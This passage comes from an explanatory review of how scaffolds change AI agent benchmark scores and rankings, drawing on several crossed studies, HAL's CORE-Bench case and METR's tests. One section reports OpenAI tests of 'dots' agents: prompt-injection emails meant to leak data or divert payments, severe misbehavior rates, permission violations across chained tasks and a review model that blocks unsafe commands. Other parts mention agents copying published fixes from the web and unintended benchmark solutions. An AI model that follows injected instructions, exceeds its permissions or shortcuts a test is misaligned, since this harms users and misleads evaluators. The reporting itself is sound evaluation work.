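GPT-5.5 scores 84.4% in the same table, with no label showing whether the score comes from a single agent. If it does, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are practically tied, but using the higher number for Opus 4.8 would give it a lead of about 4 points.

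The card for Claude Opus 4.6 also gives both single-agent and multi-agent scores, which Anthropic later corrected after finding that some answers came from unintended solutions. For the single agent, Anthropic marked three more answers as wrong. For the multi-agent system, it removed the leaked material and reran the 11 affected problems, and 8 of the answers were still correct. Each score fell by only 0.24 points, so the difference in procedure hardly matters here, though it could on a benchmark with more leaks.

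### Agents built on a released model

Some OpenAI system cards cover the tools, permissions and safety checks that products add to a model. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is a separate card for an agent with a browser, a terminal and connections to outside applications. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) covers a version of GPT-5.2 for use in Codex and distinguishes safety training in the model from protections in the product, such as isolating the agent from the rest of the computer.

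Protections in the product can change how two models compare. OpenAI measured how often its models caused unintended harm in deliberately difficult computer tasks. To compare them fairly with Claude models, it used a generic scaffold without the protections that Codex users normally have. The failure rates were 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With Auto-review, a second model that can block unsafe commands, the rates were 1.8% and 4.3%, which narrowed the gap from 19.6 percentage points to 2.5. The rates without Auto-review are better evidence about the models' own behavior, while the rates with it are closer to what users would experience with that protection on.

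The appendix on "dots" that OpenAI added to the GPT-6 Astra card on September 29, 2026 is the most detailed treatment of a new product. Dots are always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, follows up on work by email, text message or Slack, and often delegates to subagents. A time budget setting guides how long each dot works.

OpenAI reran several alignment tests in the scaffold for dots. These tests check whether an agent stays within its instructions and permissions. In simulated workplaces, severe misbehavior occurred in 0.84% of cases, slightly less often than with the same model in Codex. But dots also had stricter rules for asking users to confirm actions, which were written specifically for dots and given higher priority. The result supports the claim that dots as a product are about as safe as Codex on these tasks, but it doesn't isolate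 the effect of persistence, because the confirmation rules also differed.

Another test sent each of 100 simulated dots 500 emails, including 166 attacks designed to make the dot leak information or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks worked. Emails within one run are not independent, so it is safer to count runs. Zero failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% per run.

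Some risks became visible only when the agent worked for longer. OpenAI gave dots a chain of tasks in one workspace, where the permissions often changed from one task to the next without anyone telling the agent. With five tasks between the first and the last, OpenAI flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples. With ten, the rate was 19.7%. OpenAI found no severe violations. The model was the same in both conditions, so a test with short, separate tasks would have missed the increase. OpenAI says similar situations can arise in ordinary Codex sessions.

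The safeguards against misuse worked about as well with dots as in the baseline configuration. In both scaffolds, they blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red-teaming (simulated attacks). For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% with dots and 85% in the baseline.

For dangerous capabilities, however, OpenAI's appendix reports no new scores for dots. It refers readers to the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI treats as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI also assigns these levels by model elsewhere. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

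For cybersecurity, using the model's level for dots is reasonable, because Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework and a better scaffold cannot push dots above it. For biology and chemistry, Critical is still a level above High, so treating dots as High assumes that a cloud computer, subagents and long working times do not add enough ability to reach Critical. That may well be true, but the alignment and safeguard tests in the appendix do not measure it.

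## How much the scaffold changes scores and rankings

Several research groups have run crossed designs, which test every model with every scaffold. The scaffold accounts for nearly all the variation in scores in one study but almost none in another. Much of this disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds each study tested.

### Three models in three scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested their case for crediting the whole agent system on GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They built three scaffolds:

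- The minimal scaffold adds every step to the conversation, passes on raw error messages, never retries a failed tool call and accepts empty patches.
- The improved scaffold summarizes old steps, retrieves the relevant ones, offers fewer tools and retries after timeouts and similar failures.
- The full scaffold, the one in the disclosure card example, adds self-checks and error recovery.

Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each scaffold. The scores are the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

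| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Scaffold's average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The scaffold accounts for about 88% of the total variance in these scores, the model for 3% and the interaction between them for 9 or 10%. The models' averages are all within 1 point of the overall average, and their variance is 0.6 squared points. The scaffolds' averages are 4.9 points below the overall average, 0.1 below and 5.1 above, which gives a variance of 16.7. The interaction is the variation that these averages don't explain. For example, adding the full scaffold's average advantage to GLM-5.1's average gives 63.2, but GLM-5.1 scored 65.5 with that scaffold, 2.3 points more. The mean square of the nine differences of this kind is 1.8.

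The paper's headline ratio of 7.8 is the average variance across scaffolds (18.5) divided by the average variance across models (2.4). Both variances include the interaction of 1.8, which makes up most of the variance across models. Without the interaction, the ratio is 16.7 to 0.6, or about 30. Neither ratio is very stable, because chance could easily double the small number in the denominator.

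The design also favored a large ratio of scaffold variance to model variance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models whose coding scores ranged only from 44.6 to 45.4 on the leaderboard they used for selection. That suits a thesis about models of similar ability, but it made a small model effect likely. The minimal scaffold also lacks features that most coding products have. Without it, the scaffold variance falls from 16.7 to 6.7, which is still larger than the model variance of 0.3 and the interaction variance of 2.3.

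### Are the six ranking reversals real?

With three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds, there are nine chances for a ranking reversal, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six. Each score comes from 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

Even if all nine agent systems were equally good, noise of that size would on average add about 2.7 to the model variance, 2.7 to the scaffold variance and 5.4 to the interaction variance. The observed scaffold variance, 16.7, is far above its noise figure. The model variance, 0.6, and the interaction variance, 1.8, are below theirs, so if the noise is that large, the table gives no evidence that the models differ or that any model does unusually well or badly with a particular scaffold.

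Three of the six reversals also depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. GLM-5.1 leads Kimi K2.6 by that much in the minimal scaffold, and Kimi K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 by that much in the improved one.

Three of the six reversals occur in both runs. The other three occur only in the second, because two pairs of models tie in one scaffold each in the first. The three that occur in both runs all involve GLM-5.1 in the full scaffold. It trails GPT-5.4 by 2 or 3 points in the other two scaffolds but leads by 2 in the full one. It also trails Kimi K2.6 by 2 or 3 points in the improved scaffold but leads by 5 in the full one. These three reversals are better supported than the others, but both runs used the same 100 tasks, and a different sample might not show them.

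The nine scores changed surprisingly little between runs, none by more than 1 point. If the setup is that repeatable, the reversals are probably real for these tasks. But other reruns have varied much more.

### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, asked whether changing the scaffold changes results more than rerunning the same agent system. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. All seven attempted the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would take a skilled person at least an hour, and four also attempted 447 easier ones.

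A task counted as flipped if it passed in one of two runs and failed in the other. On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun flipped 13% of outcomes in the median case. Changing the scaffold also flipped 13%, and changing the model flipped 26%. A model mostly edited the same files across reruns and across scaffolds.

Liu and Han found flip rates of 6 to 13% between reruns, depending on the model and tasks. At those rates, two scores on 100 tasks would typically differ by roughly 2 to 4 points. All nine pairs of scores above agree within 1 point, which would be very unlikely at those rates, so either Zhang, Xu and colleagues had an unusually repeatable setup or their two runs were not fully independent.

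In Liu and Han's study, the three scaffolds' average scores across the seven models were within 1.5 points of one another on the hard tasks, and chance could explain all of the differences. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2), even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each request and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

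Some pairings of model and scaffold did differ. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set, probably because of a limit on the length of a single reply. When Qwen's reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could be due to chance.

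OpenCode did better with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but by less than 2 on the larger set. Testing only Qwen would have made OpenCode look like a poor scaffold, even though it was the best of the three with DeepSeek on the hard tasks.

A scaffold effect that appears in a single run can also disappear when runs are combined. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. With both runs combined, no difference was significant.

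In this study, whether the scaffold changed the rankings depended on how close the models were. On the larger set, the four models finished in the same order in all three scaffolds. On the hard tasks, HY4-Preview beat DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 10 points in mini-SWE-agent but lost to it by 10 points in OpenCode. Each of those scores comes from only 90 attempts, but the order within each scaffold was the same in both runs.

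Small studies can easily miss effects like these. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a 5-point difference four times out of five. So their results rule out large general differences between these three scaffolds, but the choice of scaffold could still change an individual model's score by a few points.

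### Much larger gaps on the same 45 tasks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues made the same 45 hard tasks one of six benchmarks in an October 2026 study with 52,168 runs. Each model attempted each task four times in each of four scaffolds.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
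| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

These ranking reversals are too large to dismiss as noise. Kimi K2.7 beats DeepSeek by 17 points in OpenCode but loses to it by 26 in Codex CLI. MiniMax M3 beats DeepSeek by 31 points in OpenCode but loses to it by 6 in Codex CLI. Across all pairs of models and scaffolds, the ranking reverses in 9 of 36 comparisons.

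Many of Kimi's attempts could not be graded. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recorded how often an attempt ended normally and produced a patch that the grader could apply, whether or not the patch was correct. Kimi's rate was 95% in OpenCode, 39% in Codex CLI and 26% in DeepAgents. DeepSeek's rate was at least 94% in every scaffold, and its four scores are within 5 points of one another.

Failed runs do not explain the whole gap. Even if all of Kimi's successes in Codex CLI came from runs that ended properly, it solved at most 27% of those runs, compared with at least 46% in OpenCode. This comparison is approximate because the runs that ended properly may have involved different tasks in the two scaffolds.

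The two studies on the 45 tasks share only one agent system, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode. It scored 22.2% in one study and 24.4% in Liu and Han's. The close match suggests that the studies reached different conclusions because they tested different models and scaffolds, not because they ran the benchmark differently.

The scaffold's effect also varied greatly with the kind of task. On LOCA-Bench, which tests long plans that involve a large amount of text, the four models averaged 57% in Codex CLI and between 15% and 25% in the other three scaffolds. MiniMax M3 ranged from 13% in Pi CLI to 87% in Codex CLI. On VitaBench, which simulates services such as deliveries and travel bookings, each model's scores varied by 4 to 11 points across scaffolds, plausibly because the researchers turned off the scaffolds' own tools, which left the scaffolds less to do.

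On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that lasts several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70 out of 100 in OpenCode but only 12 in both Codex CLI and Pi CLI, even though nearly all of its runs in those two scaffolds ended normally. Nobody has fully explained this gap. In 40.5% of the Pi attempts, Kimi wrote at least once that it would act and then issued no action. But those attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so this cannot be the main cause.

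### Office tasks and web research

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office, data and software tasks. A task might be to clean sales records and then write a consistent report about them. A run can earn partial credit, but it scores zero if it breaks a safety rule, for example by disclosing sensitive data.

For nine of the ten models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Part of the reason is that Qwen often called a file-reading tool, which OpenCode has but Goose does not. Other models that had the same problem read the files through the command line. Sometimes Qwen recovered from the error but then never wrote the plan or the files that the task required.

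GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first in six of the seven scaffolds, but second place in those six went to five different models. The models behind Sol have similar average scores, so a small change in score is enough to reorder them. Each combination of model and scaffold ran only once, so chance probably accounts for some of the changes in rank.

How a benchmark awards credit also affects how important the scaffold looks. With GLM-5.3, OpenCode beat Codex by only 1.8 points in average score, but it completed every part of a task 13.5 percentage points more often. Yao and colleagues also chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this raised the rate of full completion by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed the average score by no more than 0.14.

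In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks, such as web research and reading files, with three attempts per question. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In the third, the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out.

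The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. The model scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, after Starace excluded runs that a software fault had spoiled. But ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28-point gap reflects both the different tools and the different ways the scaffolds organize the work.

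The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so they are easier to compare. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.2% with the scaffold that used a planner, actor and rater, and 86.0% with the one in which it wrote the whole plan first. That gap of about 11 points is still enough to change many rankings.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. A statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all five models equally.

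The planner, actor and rater raised the three Claude models' scores on the harder questions by 19 to 28 points, compared with 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5. Claude models may benefit more from this setup. But the search tool used each provider's own search service where one was available, so part of Claude's gain could come from Anthropic's search service.

In Yao and colleagues' results, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (the correlation was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). So better models may become less sensitive to the scaffold on tasks that are fairly easy for them but remain sensitive on harder ones, though two studies are too few to establish this.

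### Scores that barely move and costs that do

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* used 50 command-line tasks and ran each model once in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% in Goose and 50% in the other two. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The 95% interval for that 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the result is compatible with anything from no scaffold effect to a large one.

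The paper's tables are also slightly inconsistent. In four of the six combinations, the failure table lists one or two fewer solved tasks than the pass rates imply. If the failure table's counts are right, the largest gap is 10 points instead of 8.

The fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task between OpenCode and Goose probably overstates how much more OpenCode used. Goose's total works out to only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn. Scaffolds usually resend the instructions and earlier steps with each request, and those alone should take up more than that. The scaffolds may count tokens differently, which the paper lists as a possible cause. In Yao and colleagues' tests, OpenCode used only a third more tokens per task than Goose (331,000 versus 249,000).

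More careful measurements still show large cost differences between scaffolds for some models. Liu and Han found that with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 3 to 4 times as much per attempt as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the costs of all three scaffolds were within 10% of one another.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds, even though it sent the shortest instructions. The model took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step resent a longer history.

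### Estimates from existing leaderboards

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the model and the scaffold by running regressions on existing results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy, after adjusting for the number of variables. Adding information about the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding information about the model.

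This is weaker evidence than a crossed design would give. Most scaffolds on that leaderboard ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether a high score comes from a good scaffold or an easy benchmark. The regression also holds cost fixed, and because expensive models tend to be better, the cost variable may account for part of the models' effect. The result concerns accuracy at a given price, which is where scaffolds seem to differ most.

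Gundlach and colleagues also measured how well a ranking in one scaffold predicts the ranking in another, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if they are exactly opposite. Without ties, the chance that a random pair of models keeps its order is

(1 + τ) / 2.

For the two scaffolds tested on GAIA, the Kendall's τ between the model rankings was 0.17. This means that two models picked at random had about a 58% chance of being ranked in the same order under both scaffolds, not much better than the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. On the science benchmark SciCode, the rankings stayed largely the same.

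A scaffold can change scores a lot without changing the ranking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite results from the same leaderboard for a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the leaderboard's generalist scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude led by 22 points in either scaffold. Defenders of a common scaffold expect comparisons to work this way. But the effect was not equal for every model, since o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

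*Agent psychometrics*, a 2026 paper by Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues that Zhang, Xu and colleagues discuss, estimates separate abilities for models and scaffolds. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for the difficulty of each question. In a simple version, if θ_M is the model's ability, θ_H the scaffold's ability and d the difficulty of the task, the chance p of solving the task follows from

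log(p / (1 − p)) = θ_M + θ_H − d.

Researchers do not need to test every combination of model and scaffold, because the formula can place them all on one scale if enough of them overlap. Zhang, Xu and colleagues see this method as an independent test of their own thesis, which would be in doubt if scaffold abilities varied much less than model abilities. They report that the paper's leaderboard analysis also points to substantial scaffold effects.

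However, the formula has no term for interaction between model and scaffold. It implies that a good scaffold helps every model by the same amount on this scale, so it cannot predict that two models will swap ranks when the scaffold changes. The results for Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek do not fit that assumption, although it may work well enough for scaffolds that connect reliably to every model.

### Causes outside the model and scaffold

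Two runs with the same model and scaffold can still differ in how they access the model, what computer they run on and what the environment allows. Some of these differences change scores as much as the scaffold differences above.

The interface to the model can change scores a lot, as MiniMax's 23-point difference on tau-bench showed. In Starace's study, Anthropic's interface sometimes returned an error code that its own software could not read, which ended the run. This happened mostly in the two planning scaffolds, so from the final scores alone, a connection fault would look like an effect of the scaffold. If the spoiled runs count as failures, Opus 4.7's gap on the harder questions shrinks from 28 points to 14. On the easier questions it grows from 3 to 13, because ReAct then looks much better than the others.

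Anthropic found that changing only the computing resources moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by six points, more than most of the scaffold differences in Liu and Han's study. A scaffold that starts more processes will probably run out of memory or time sooner.

Internet access can affect models very differently. In Liu and Han's early tests, the agent systems could go online, and DeepSeek and Qwen models found the human developers' fix on GitHub in 71% of their runs. Of those runs, 96% passed, compared with 71% of the runs that never used the network. Claude models looked up the fix in only 4 of 445 runs. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked access. Keeping them would have made the DeepSeek and Qwen models look better relative to Claude for a reason unrelated to programming skill.

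The software that connects a scaffold to a benchmark can have an even larger effect. Liu and Han cite the study *Claw-SWE-bench*, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. The five scaffolds in that study differed by 27 points, and it is hard to know how much of that gap is due to the quality of their connections.

The effect of a model setting can also depend on the scaffold. When Liu and Han turned off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. Those changes come from only 45 tasks, so the small increases could be noise.

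### Why the studies disagree

When the same variance split is applied to the published scores of the larger crossed studies, the results differ widely between studies. Figures are in squared percentage points, except those for Yao and colleagues, which are in squared score points. The interaction column also includes chance variation.

| Study | Models × scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
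|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 100 tasks | 3 × 3 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 |
| Liu and Han, 45 hard tasks | 7 × 3 | 257 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, same 45 tasks | 4 × 4 | 63 | 62 | 60 |
| Yao and colleagues, 274 tasks, all models | 10 × 7 | 27 | 6 | 20 |
| Yao and colleagues, without the two weakest models | 8 × 7 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The last two rows come from the same experiment. With all ten models, the model variance is more than four times the scaffold variance. Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the two variances are almost equal. So how much models seem to matter relative to scaffolds depends on which models a researcher includes.

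The choice of models explains much of the difference between the first two rows. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models that were nearly tied, while Liu and Han included models that solved from 26% to 82% of the hard tasks on average. Leaving out Liu and Han's strongest and weakest models reduces the model variance from 257 to about 28, but the scaffold variance is still only about 2. The choice of scaffolds has to explain the rest. Liu and Han compared three finished products that people use every day, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues built one scaffold to be worse than the others.

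In the third row, the scaffolds are also real products, but some models could not work properly in some of them, which raised both the scaffold variance and the interaction. This effect matters to anyone who wants to run Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI, but it is weak evidence of how two scaffolds compare when both work reliably with the model.

Liu and Han point to results from *Agents' Last Exam* that are closer to their own. Scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of models, because a range usually grows with the number of items compared. Most combinations of model and scaffold were also run only once.

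Rankings were usually steadier when the models' average scores were further apart. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Gemma-4-31B averaged about 9 to 13 points less than the eight models above it and scored below all eight in every scaffold. The models just behind GPT-5.6 Sol averaged within a point or two of one another, and their order changed from one scaffold to another. However, MiniMax M3 averaged 10 points more than DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview on the 45 hard tasks but scored lower in Codex CLI, where nearly 30% of MiniMax's runs failed to end normally with a usable patch.

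## Whether one scaffold can be fair to every model

A common scaffold is fair to two models if it suits both about equally well, so that i(M₁, H₀) and i(M₂, H₀) roughly cancel. Two well-documented cases give conflicting evidence about how safely testers can assume this. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) found that its common scaffold badly underrated one model. METR found that its general-purpose scaffolds did about as well as the products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in both cases, which helps us work out why the results differ.

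### A new model that looked worse than the old one

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent system can reproduce the results of published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the system has to install the libraries a paper's code needs, run the code, and answer questions from the output and figures. HAL's developers built one scaffold, CORE-Agent, for the benchmark so that they could change the model and keep everything else the same.

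In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was reported to have scored 42% on CORE-Bench with the CORE-Agent scaffold. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, had scored 51%, so the new model looked worse. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then reported that Opus 4.5 did far better in a scaffold that uses Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) presents the results of a three-day check of his report.

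| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks solved, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −4 |

Opus 4.1 falls from first to last among the four models, and Opus 4.5 rises from third to first. Four of the six pairs change order.

Some of these results depend on which CORE-Agent runs are compared. HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists two for each of these models, one with a "High" reasoning setting that allows 4,096 reasoning tokens. The table above gives each model's better run, as HAL's announcement did. That was the High run for both Sonnet models but the other run for Opus 4.1, which scored 42.2% in its High run, the same as in Claude Code. If only the High runs are used, two pairs of models change order between CORE-Agent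 and Claude Code, and a third pair is tied in CORE-Agent.

Each combination also ran only once. With 45 tasks, the standard error of one score is about 7 points, so chance could easily explain Opus 4.1's 9-point drop but could not plausibly explain Opus 4.5's 36-point gain. Opus 4.5 goes from 9 points behind Opus 4.1 to 36 ahead, a swing of 44 points with a standard error of about 14. Starting from Opus 4.1's High run, the swing is 36 points, still about two and a half standard errors. So Claude Code very probably helped Opus 4.5 more than it helped Opus 4.1, but it may not have hurt Opus 4.1.

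Higher spending does not explain the gain. According to HAL's summary page for *Claude Code*, the Opus 4.5 run cost $87, compared with $169 for the run in CORE-Agent at the same listed setting. On the same basis, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were also cheaper in Claude Code, but Sonnet 4 cost more ($66, compared with $50). (HAL's figures ignore the discounts that providers give for repeated text.)

HAL now lists Opus 4.5 in Claude Code at 95%, but the rise from 78% came from corrected grading. HAL's developers had originally run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. If the result was the same every time, a tiny rounding difference could count as an error. Other tasks were vague enough to have more than one valid answer. The developers checked eight of Opus 4.5's answers by hand and marked them correct, and they dropped one task because a dataset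 it needed was no longer online. The leaderboard gives a hand-checked score only for this system, so the 95% should not be compared with the 42% for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, where some rejected answers might also have been correct.

### Two explanations from HAL

HAL's developers were unsure why the scaffold mattered so much and offered two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code. Or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may get in the way of more capable models, though they helped less capable ones. The best systems solved only about 20% of the benchmark when the developers created it.

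The tuning hypothesis fits the large gains of the two 4.5 models. It doesn't explain why the score of Sonnet 4, an older model, also rose by six tasks, unless Anthropic was already tuning for Claude Code by then. The instructions hypothesis fits Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.1 had the best CORE-Agent score of any model on the leaderboard, so the instructions can't have hindered it much.

Results on other benchmarks somewhat support the instructions hypothesis. Opus 4.5 led the SWE-bench team's February 2026 ranking in mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model almost no instructions. If Opus 4.5 relied heavily on Claude Code, it should have struggled there. But fixing a bug is different from getting an old research project to run, and Claude Code may have features that help mainly with the latter.

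Like CORE-Agent, HAL's generalist scaffold suited some models better than others. On CORE-Bench Hard, GPT-5 solved 5 tasks with the generalist scaffold, while OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, at its high setting, solved 16. Each solved 12 in the runs that HAL lists under *CORE-Agent*. Neither scaffold is native to either model, so a model and a scaffold can be mismatched even when the scaffold isn't a model developer's own product.

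This is a problem for Zhu and colleagues' proposal to make smolagents the reference scaffold, because HAL's developers built CORE-Agent with that library. The library may not be the cause, since CORE-Agent adds its own instructions, but a shared, public scaffold still produced a misleading ranking.

### How HAL changed its approach

HAL's developers planned their evaluations assuming that models and scaffolds were loosely coupled, so they could use the same scaffold across models without distorting the comparison. In the notation above, they expected i(M, H) to be small. They write that they always knew this assumption might break one day, and that the Opus 4.5 result suggests "this day might be here".

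In December 2025 they were considering looking for scaffolds that suit particular models, and asking outsiders to suggest strong ones. They also called on AI companies to disclose the scaffold behind every published score. They planned to open a private test set built from different papers because Opus 4.5 had passed 80% on CORE-Bench. That set could also show whether the Claude Code result holds on tasks nobody has been able to tune for.

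According to its home page, Princeton University's *HAL* has paused adding new models to its leaderboards and is now focusing on measuring the reliability of agents, including how consistent and predictable they are.

The CORE-Bench board now mixes scaffolds. Four of its 49 rows use Claude Code, all for Claude models. In CORE-Agent, Gemini 3 Pro scores 40.0%, one task fewer than Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code is almost 38 points higher than Gemini's. The board has no row for GPT-5 in Codex or for Gemini in Gemini CLI. Adding a native scaffold for one developer corrected that developer's scores but made the comparison with other developers' models less fair.

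### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measured most of its time horizons (the task lengths that models complete half the time) with one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. Readers often asked whether Claude Code and Codex should do much better, given how much work has gone into them, and a METR researcher addressed that question in February 2026.

| Scaffold | How it chooses the next action | Designed for |
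|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model acts, sees the result and acts again | Any model |
| Triframe | One subagent advises, several propose actions, several rate them, and the top-rated action runs | Reasoning models in general; METR first built it for o1-preview |
| Codex | A simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files | OpenAI's models |
| Claude Code | A simple loop that can start subagents to search code or plan | Anthropic's models |

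The two products also have much longer prompts, which tell the model, for example, to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

METR already had time horizons for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared each model's two scaffolds with a bootstrap. This method draws many random samples from the results, recalculates both time horizons for each sample, and counts how often one is longer than the other. An even match gives about 50%, and a conventionally significant win needs about 97.5%. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, so the two were about even for Opus 4.5. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of samples, so Triframe was probably a little better for GPT-5, but the difference was not significant.

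These figures don't prove that the scaffolds are equal, because time horizons have wide margins of error and a modest advantage for either product could have gone unnoticed. METR concludes only that using the products "doesn't make a huge difference" for these two models.

The researcher ran several checks that could have favored the products, Codex and Claude Code. Where either did much worse than METR's scaffold on a task, the researcher read the transcripts for technical faults. In some cases the grading code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and the researcher rescored those runs.

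Another possibility was that the products needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, in every scaffold. The researcher plotted how performance rose with the number of tokens used, counting every unfinished run as a failure. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly leveled off at the limit, so a larger budget might have helped. The researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

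METR names other limits too. The software connecting the products to its tasks was still rough, and prompts discouraging the agents from giving up early might have improved the results moderately. Some requests to the models timed out, though METR doubts that this mattered much. The researcher also thought it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for coding, would have done much better in Codex than the ordinary GPT-5, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

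One reason the products gained so little may be that people mostly use them interactively, while METR's tasks have no user. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do further work. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A user can correct such mistakes as they happen. When there is no user, features that help a programmer at a keyboard may do nothing or even cause trouble.

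### The criticism that METR's scaffolds must be worse

In April 2026, critics on an online forum argued that METR's scaffold was almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, so METR's chart had understated what the best AI systems could do since both products came out. They cited software engineers, many of whom felt that AI coding had improved dramatically during 2025 and gave the new products much of the credit. A METR staff member replied that METR had already tested both products, and the critics corrected their post.

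The critics had also assumed that Inspect was METR's proprietary scaffold. METR (2026) describes Inspect as an open-source evaluation framework developed by the UK's AI Security Institute. METR runs its tests on Inspect, using ReAct or Triframe as the scaffold.

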